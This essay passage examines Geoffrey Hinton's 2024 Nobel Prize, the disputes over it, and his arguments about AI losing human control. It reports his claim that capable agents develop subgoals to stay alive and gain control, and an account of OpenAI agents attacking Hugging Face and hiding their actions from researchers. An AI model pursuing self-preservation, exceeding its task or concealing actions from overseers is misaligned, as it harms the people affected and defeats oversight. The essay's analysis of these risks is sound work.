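Many physicists were less interested in Hinton's warning than in whether the prize-winning work was physics. Jonathan Pritchard, an astrophysicist at Imperial College London, found it "hard to see that this is a physics discovery" and guessed that the Nobel had been "hit by AI hype". The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said the research "falls into the field of computer science". Both comments appear in Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels*. According to BetaKit's *‘AI godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton co-wins 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024), Hossenfelder also said on YouTube that the committee hadn't thought of such a prize "until everyone was using ChatGPT".

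The criticism did not fit Hopfield well. A physics blog post, *This is not physics!* (2024), mocked Hossenfelder for mistaking him for a computer scientist, when he had won the Buckley Prize and the Dirac Medal and been president of the American Physical Society. Durrani (2024), in *AI enters the fold with the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics*, explained that Hopfield had based his network on the physics of spin glasses, a kind of disordered magnet. Durrani also suspected that physicists would have complained of being overlooked if Hopfield and Hinton had won the medicine prize instead.

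The science writer Anil Ananthaswamy defended Hinton's share of the prize too, since the Boltzmann machine also uses the concept of energy. But he conceded that the link with physics had become more tenuous as the field developed. That seems about right. The honoured work has enough physics in it to qualify, but Hossenfelder's point about timing is hard to dismiss, because the work was about 40 years old and ChatGPT had been released less than two years before the prize.

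*The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize misses the point* (Wadhwa, 2024) describes a separate dispute over credit, in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber was among the critics. Neither dispute has much bearing on Hinton's warnings, because a better claim to be a physicist, or to have been first, wouldn't make him a better forecaster.

### Whether the prize makes him an authority

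A Toronto Star columnist attacked Hinton's forecasts in a piece that the newsletter Disconnect republished. The columnist argued that Hinton's success in advancing AI doesn't make him the person to ask about its effects on society, and accused him of falling for the "ELIZA effect", named after a 1960s chatbot whose users credited it with understanding it didn't have. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, had told the columnist in 2023 that people like Hinton "would rather think about this imaginary sci-fi villain" than about their own part in present harms.

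The day after the announcement, Krietzberg called an AI takeover a "scientifically dubious, hypothetical scenario" in *The Nobel Prize and the mainstreaming of AI’s X-Risk* and collected earlier statements from people who agreed. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, had called the idea "preposterously ridiculous". Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, had said that "there's no more evidence now than there was in 1950" for such risks.

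Krietzberg's own argument was that a takeover would require machine sentience, and that language models struggle with anything unlike their training data. The first point doesn't answer Hinton's argument about subgoals, which doesn't depend on sentience. The second is much less convincing now that AI has produced new mathematical proofs. Whittaker's comparison with 1950 fails for the same reason if it is about ability. It is stronger if it is about takeover, because Hinton offered an argument for that risk but no example.

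Krietzberg also claimed that if governments properly regulated today's AI, with human oversight and an easy way to intervene, the world would be ready for more powerful systems. Hinton would probably welcome those rules, but he doubts that a way of intervening in today's systems would still work on one cleverer than its users. This disagreement matters more than the one about science fiction.

Hinton had told CNN in 2023 that present harms "weren't as existentially serious". Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that they deserve less work, since people are already suffering from them and often know what would help.

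The prize is some evidence of Hinton's good judgement. Most people in AI once told him that neural networks would never learn to handle natural language, and they were wrong. That is a reason to listen when he predicts what networks will be able to do, but a much weaker reason to trust him on whether people can control them. He had also misjudged the timing himself, and LeCun, whose credentials are nearly as good, reached the opposite conclusion.

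Hinton may have slightly overstated what the award recognised. When BetaKit asked how he reconciled the prize with his warnings, he said the Nobel committee had also recognised his advocacy for safety. The official citation mentions only the "discoveries and inventions".

His allies still used the prize to support their cause. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, congratulated both laureates. Aguirre, its executive director, wrote that they had "just as importantly" been critical in sounding the alarm. In a forum discussion, *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?*, one person valued the prize for outreach, because "nobody can convincingly doubt his respectability". Outreach is a sensible reason to value it, since respectability can make people more willing to consider an argument but doesn't improve the argument itself.

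In Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, Y Cooper, a mathematician who studies deep learning, worried about what the prize would encourage. Cooper noted that the 2024 Peace Prize went to Nihon Hidankyo, a group working to end nuclear war, decades after other Nobels had rewarded the science behind the bomb. Cooper argued that prizes show researchers what society values, and that people who put ethics before their jobs would be better models, such as Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project once the Nazi threat had ended, and Whittaker, who had voiced Google workers' objections to a military contract. Whittaker, however, thinks Hinton's main fear has no basis in evidence.

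### Effects on opinion and policy

Mind Matters (2024), citing the *New York Times*, reported that Hinton expected the prize to make people listen more closely to his warnings. By December he had some evidence that they were at least listening. Strangers were asking him for selfies, a flight attendant had announced his presence over the intercom, and he had been invited to join Peace Prize laureates in a webinar on AI and nuclear weapons. "It will make people take me more seriously," he said in University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows, ‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton heads to* (2024). The webinar invitation is the best evidence because it came from people with a serious purpose, but he had been famous since 2023, and some such invitations would have come anyway.

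It is much harder to tell whether the prize changed anyone's mind. No published poll seems to isolate its effect. A good test would have been to ask the same people the same question shortly before and after 8 October 2024, and compare those who had heard about the prize with those who hadn't. Surveys from 2026 can measure how worried people are, but they can't separate the prize's effect from that of two years of new products and other news.

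Public opinion has not moved in AI's favour. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in May 2026 that public perception was "quite negative and seems to be getting worse", Ortutay and O'Brien reported. She was talking about the damage that the OpenAI trial might do, which is one of many possible causes. People can also view AI negatively without sharing Hinton's fear of machines taking control, for example because they resent losing work to a machine.

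The evidence on policy is no clearer. California passed its AI safety law, SB 53, a year after the prize, but its legislature had passed the more demanding SB 1047 before it. In September 2026, several heads of state issued a joint statement titled "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", to which the Future of Life Institute published a response. The title resembles the language of Hinton's speeches, but by then the leaders had two more years of AI progress to worry about.

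## What Hinton said during Nobel week in December 2024

In Stockholm, Hinton had time to explain the reasoning that the October reports mostly lacked. He gave most of it in an interview recorded on 6 December, then held a press conference on the 7th, lectured on the 8th and spoke at the banquet on the 10th.

### Two kinds of risk

At an event in Sweden on 4 December, Hinton complained about journalists who mix up different kinds of risk, AI Sweden (2024) reported. Two days later, he told Nobel Prize Outreach that short-term risks arise while people are still in charge, mainly because some of them misuse AI. The existential threat, he said, is that AI itself takes over.

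The short-term risks Hinton named included job losses that widen the gap between rich and poor, fake videos that corrupt elections, cyberattacks, and viruses designed with AI, which could let "one crazy person" cause endless chaos. He thought it was crazy to release the weights of large models, because anyone can then retrain them for such purposes.

Hinton worried less about discrimination. He said that a model trained on past parole decisions that favoured white prisoners would favour them too, but that researchers could freeze the model and measure its bias. This is harder with people, who behave differently when they notice they are being measured. His point is fair for a simple parole model, but less reassuring for systems that can hide what they are doing, as he said in 2026 that OpenAI's agents had done.

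The short-term risks differ from the threat of superintelligence in who is in charge, people or the AI itself. "Short-term" is a slightly misleading name, since unemployment could last for decades and Hinton thought superintelligence might be only five years away. He made the distinction more clearly in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026), where he contrasted "bad actors misusing AI" with "AI itself becoming a bad actor". He added that each problem needs its own solution. Authenticating genuine videos would probably deal with fakes, for example, but would not help against viruses.

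Hinton said that phishing attacks had risen by 1,200% the year before, probably largely because of language models, but that figure doesn't hold up. It almost certainly comes from SlashNext (2023), a company that sells phishing protection. The company reported 1,265% more malicious phishing emails over the year to the third quarter of 2023, or almost 14 times as many. In BetaNews' *Phishing emails increase over 1,200 percent since ChatGPT launch*, its chief executive acknowledged "some debate about the true influence of generative AI" on cybercrime.

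The industry group APWG counted about 4.7 million phishing attacks in 2022 and nearly 5 million in 2023, a rise of around 5%. It mainly counts phishing sites, so it could miss a surge in emails that link to the same few sites, but it would be very unlikely to miss a general thirteenfold increase. Phishing by telephone did grow quickly, with one APWG member seeing nearly 260% more of it in late 2023 than a year earlier. AI may well have made phishing more convincing, but Hinton's number is one vendor's count and a poor measure of the whole problem.

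### The argument about control

Hinton's argument in the interview has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will become more intelligent than people.
2. Less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones.
3. So people can't assume that they will stay in control of AI.

Hinton said that leading researchers disagree about when the first premise will come true but hardly at all about whether it will. He based the second on experience, and could think of only one good exception, a baby controlling its mother. He said that people who say everything will be fine are crazy, and so are people who think a takeover is inevitable. He wanted basic research on whether control is possible.

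The second premise is the weaker one. Hinton's evidence comes from animals and people, and the less intelligent side did not design the more intelligent one in any of those cases. Hinton's reply was that engineers write only the procedure by which a neural network learns. The network then extracts its structure from data, so nobody has programmed the result or knows exactly how it will behave. That is true, and it means that having built the network is not much of a guarantee. But engineers still choose the data and the rewards, so they have much more influence over the network than chickens have over farmers.

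The premise also often fails in human society, where voters and ministers give orders to scientists much cleverer than they are. The scientists accept this because they need salaries and live under the same laws. Whether the comparison helps depends on how long AI systems will need people.

Yann LeCun told *Time* in February 2024 that it was a fallacy to think that "because a system is intelligent, it wants to take control". He said this was false even among people, whose leaders are not the smartest.

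LeCun is right that intelligence and ambition are different, but Hinton's later versions of the argument don't assume that AI is ambitious. He said that a smart AI agent would quickly develop two subgoals, to "stay alive" and to "get more control" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). An agent can't finish a task if someone switches it off, and more control makes almost any task easier.

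In September 2026 Hinton gave the example of an AI that has to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, Ma reported. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. Hinton therefore thinks more intelligence would prevent this crude misunderstanding, but it wouldn't remove the subgoal of taking control. Even a benevolent system would often do that "because that's the way to get stuff done".

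Hinton had no real case to point to in 2024, but he had one by July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hinton, their task was to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and they learned to collaborate and conspired to hide their actions from the researchers. OpenAI later disclosed more hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. This is good evidence that agents can take harmful steps nobody asked for and that containment can fail more than once. It is weaker evidence about AI takeover, because the agents' task was already a kind of hacking and people found out what they had done.

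LeCun's answer is to remove the danger by building systems that can act only to achieve the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. Today's leading models don't work that way, but if someone can make a very capable system that does, Hinton's argument loses most of its force.

### From the baby to "maternal instincts"

In December 2024 Hinton treated a baby's control over its mother as only an exception to the rule that less intelligent things don't control more intelligent ones. He played it down, pointing out that a mother isn't much more intelligent than her baby and that evolution "had to put a lot of work into making that happen". In August 2025 he based a proposal on the same exception, telling a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI "maternal instincts" because mother and baby were "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more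 intelligent one.

A baby doesn't really control its mother, though. It can make her get up at night, but she decides where it lives and what it may put in its mouth. Under Hinton's proposal, AI would care for people but they wouldn't control it, so he accepts the conclusion of his own argument. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies", he told Rogelberg in 2026.

Many people disliked this idea. Sina's *图灵奖和诺奖双料得主辛顿绝望改口* (2026), a Chinese article that collects the criticism, reports that the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li could not accept it because she thought it gave up human dignity. A commenter asked what happens when the mother decides that motorcycles are too dangerous. The worry is hard to dismiss, because people who care about us often overrule us.

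A caring AI might let people live well but give them no say in how they live. Hinton would presumably reply that this is better than extinction, which is true but sets a low standard.

The same article makes an objection from evolutionary biology. Hamilton's rule, from 1964, gives the condition under which evolution favours helping another creature:

r × B > C

Here r is how closely the two are related, B is the benefit to the one who gets help, and C is the cost to the helper. For a mother and child r is 0.5, so evolution favours her helping if the child gains more than twice what she loses. For an AI and a person r is zero, so no benefit can outweigh a cost to the helper.

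But the rule explains how care evolved. It doesn't limit what training can produce, because developers can directly reward a system for caring, with no genes involved. People also love children they aren't related to. Hinton mentioned in the December interview that he had adopted a child in Peru. The objection does show that nobody should expect AI to start caring about people by itself.

A harder problem is whether the care would last in a system that can rewrite its own code. In 2025 Hinton thought it mostly would, since most of these AI mothers wouldn't want people to die and so would keep the instinct. His reasoning holds for deliberate changes, because a system that truly cared would foresee the harm, but not if the care was faulty to begin with or if a mistake in building the next version weakens it.

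By October 2026 Hinton was less sure. At the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, he questioned whether developers could instil a protective drive that would survive such changes, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). He still thought they had to try, saying "we're toast" if they don't make AI care about us.

### Training on good behaviour

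In December 2024, Hinton had a simpler idea of how to make AI behave, which he compared to bringing up a child. Parents can reward and punish, but "the main control you have is demonstrating good behaviour", which the child then copies. He objected to training chatbots on everything available, including the diaries of serial killers, because nobody would teach a child to read from those.

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have since tested something close to this on older Claude models (Kutasov et al., 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). Training on stories of AIs behaving well helped, as Hinton would expect, and so did training on documents about how Claude should act and why. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero.

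They also trained a model directly on cases like those in the test. Its test scores improved, but it did no better on separate audits. This is awkward for Hinton, because showing a model the right behaviour in the relevant situation is the simplest way to teach by example. Examples seem to generalise better when they also explain why the behaviour is good.

Even then, they may not carry over far. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training, which aims to make a model act as people intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Hinton was right that training on good behaviour has an effect, but the evidence so far doesn't support relying on it as the main way to control a system cleverer than the people training it.

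### How soon

Hinton told Nobel Prize Outreach that there was a 50% chance of AI smarter than people in between five and 20 years. Remembering that he had said the same a year earlier, he half-jokingly changed it to between four and 19, which kept the window at roughly 2028 to 2043. He thought it might take much longer, and that it was "just possible" it would come a bit sooner. If half the probability lies inside the window and most of the rest after it, the date by which he thought such AI more likely than not is close to 2043, the late end of his range.

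In October 2026, Hinton called it plausible that AI would outperform people at almost all intellectual tasks within the next decade, EconoTimes reported. "Plausible" isn't a probability, so it is hard to say whether his forecast has changed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives later dates for a harder milestone. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, said 2047. A single hard-to-automate occupation could delay this milestone by years, so the panel may not disagree with Hinton much.

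In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said of Hinton that "all of his predictions have been wrong" and called his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity "not grounded on science". Constantin reported that Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. Hinton said that if you heard a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, "you wouldn't get on the bus".

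"All" is plainly wrong, since Hinton expected neural networks to master language when most of his field did not. But he was badly wrong in 2016, when he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years. Huang also has a point about the 10% to 20%, which is a personal judgement and not a measured rate like a bus company's crash record. The bus comparison also leaves out what people lose by staying off, and Hinton himself thinks AI's benefits are too great to give up. But a rough judgement can still justify precautions, and Huang would need some reason to think the true figure is tiny.

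Hinton has made at least one forecast that will be easy to check. In *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, Booth (2026) reported his 3 November warning that AI could trigger a major incident in 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary outage of the banking system or electricity supply.

### The press conference and the lecture

On 7 December a reporter asked Hinton about safety and regulation, and he talked about lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. "There isn't going to be any regulation there", he said, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). He pointed out that European rules exempt military uses of AI, and said the major arms suppliers were in an arms race.

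He was right about the exemption, but it doesn't prove that governments will never limit such weapons. National security is mostly a matter for the EU's member states, so the AI Act was an unlikely place for a ban, and a treaty would be a more natural one. Hinton had reason to be gloomy about that too, since he had backed a ban in an open letter in October 2013, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, and 11 years later there was still no treaty.

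Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who shared the chemistry prize, sat on the same panel and was more hopeful about regulation in general. In GMA's *Nobel laureates urge strong AI regulation*, he recommended "fast and nimble" rules that build on existing ones for fields such as health care and transport. That approach could work for a medical chatbot, but it offers little for weapons, because the government that would have to enforce the rules also buys the weapons.

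Hinton also said he wished he had thought about safety earlier. The day before, he had told his interviewer that Alan Turing implied in the early 1950s that machines smarter than people would be the end of us. Hinton had put that warning aside because superintelligence seemed a long way off.

Hinton's lecture on 8 December was about Boltzmann machines and did not discuss AI risk. In it, he called backpropagation, the standard learning method, "rather implausible as a theory of how the brain works". Two days earlier he had said that AI systems work in a way "very like the way we work", and had used this to compare training them with raising a child. The two statements can be true together, since brains and networks both learn from experience without a programmer. But if they learn by different methods, there is less reason to expect a network to resemble its teachers as a child does.

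### The banquet speech and the companies

Hinton spoke for only a few minutes at the banquet on 10 December. He began with the benefits of AI, saying that higher productivity would be "a wonderful advance for all humanity" if people shared it equally. He then warned of mass surveillance and divisive echo chambers, as well as the phishing, engineered viruses and autonomous weapons he had already mentioned that week. He also said that the new AI was better at modelling human intuition than human reasoning. That was reasonable in 2024 but has dated quickly now that AI proves theorems. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”* has the full text.

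He then turned to the existential threat. "We have no idea whether we can stay in control," he said. He added that there was now evidence that companies "motivated by short-term profits" would not make safety their top priority.

He didn't tell the guests what the evidence was. He probably had OpenAI in mind, given his remark about Sam Altman in October. In May 2024 the company had broken up its team for controlling superintelligence, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Leike resigned and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". His testimony is strong because he knew how the company divided its resources, but it concerns only one company. In 2025 Hinton added that the big companies were lobbying for less regulation when there was hardly any.

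OpenAI had answered in October that its systems were the safest as well as the most capable. This doesn't contradict Hinton, since a company can take safety seriously and still put it second when a rival is about to release a better model. By September 2026 the companies had a better answer. Ma reported that OpenAI and SpaceX had backed Anthropic's call to slow the development of the most advanced models. Hinton thought this was better than nothing but still wanted independent tests.

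Profit is probably not the whole explanation either. Hinton told Rogelberg in 2026 that short-term profits drive the owners, while researchers are mostly curious about the problem in front of them. His own career fits his description of researchers. He spent decades working on neural networks, much of that time at universities, before he worried about where they might lead.

Anthropic is the hardest case for Hinton's claim, because it talks about the dangers more than its rivals do. In *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), Hinton said it was good that the company was at least giving warnings, but he was not convinced by its argument that it should press on in case China gets there first. He asked whether one should work for such a company in the hope that it wins, or "just try and slow everything down anyway". Kennedy describes him as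 firmly in favour of slowing down.

The argument for pressing on holds only if the careful company stays careful while it races and doesn't make everyone else race harder. Kennedy notes that Anthropic had not yet made a net profit and had committed to spending $1 trillion on infrastructure, which will make it expensive to slow down alone. But Hinton's position isn't entirely settled. Two months earlier he had said that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes.
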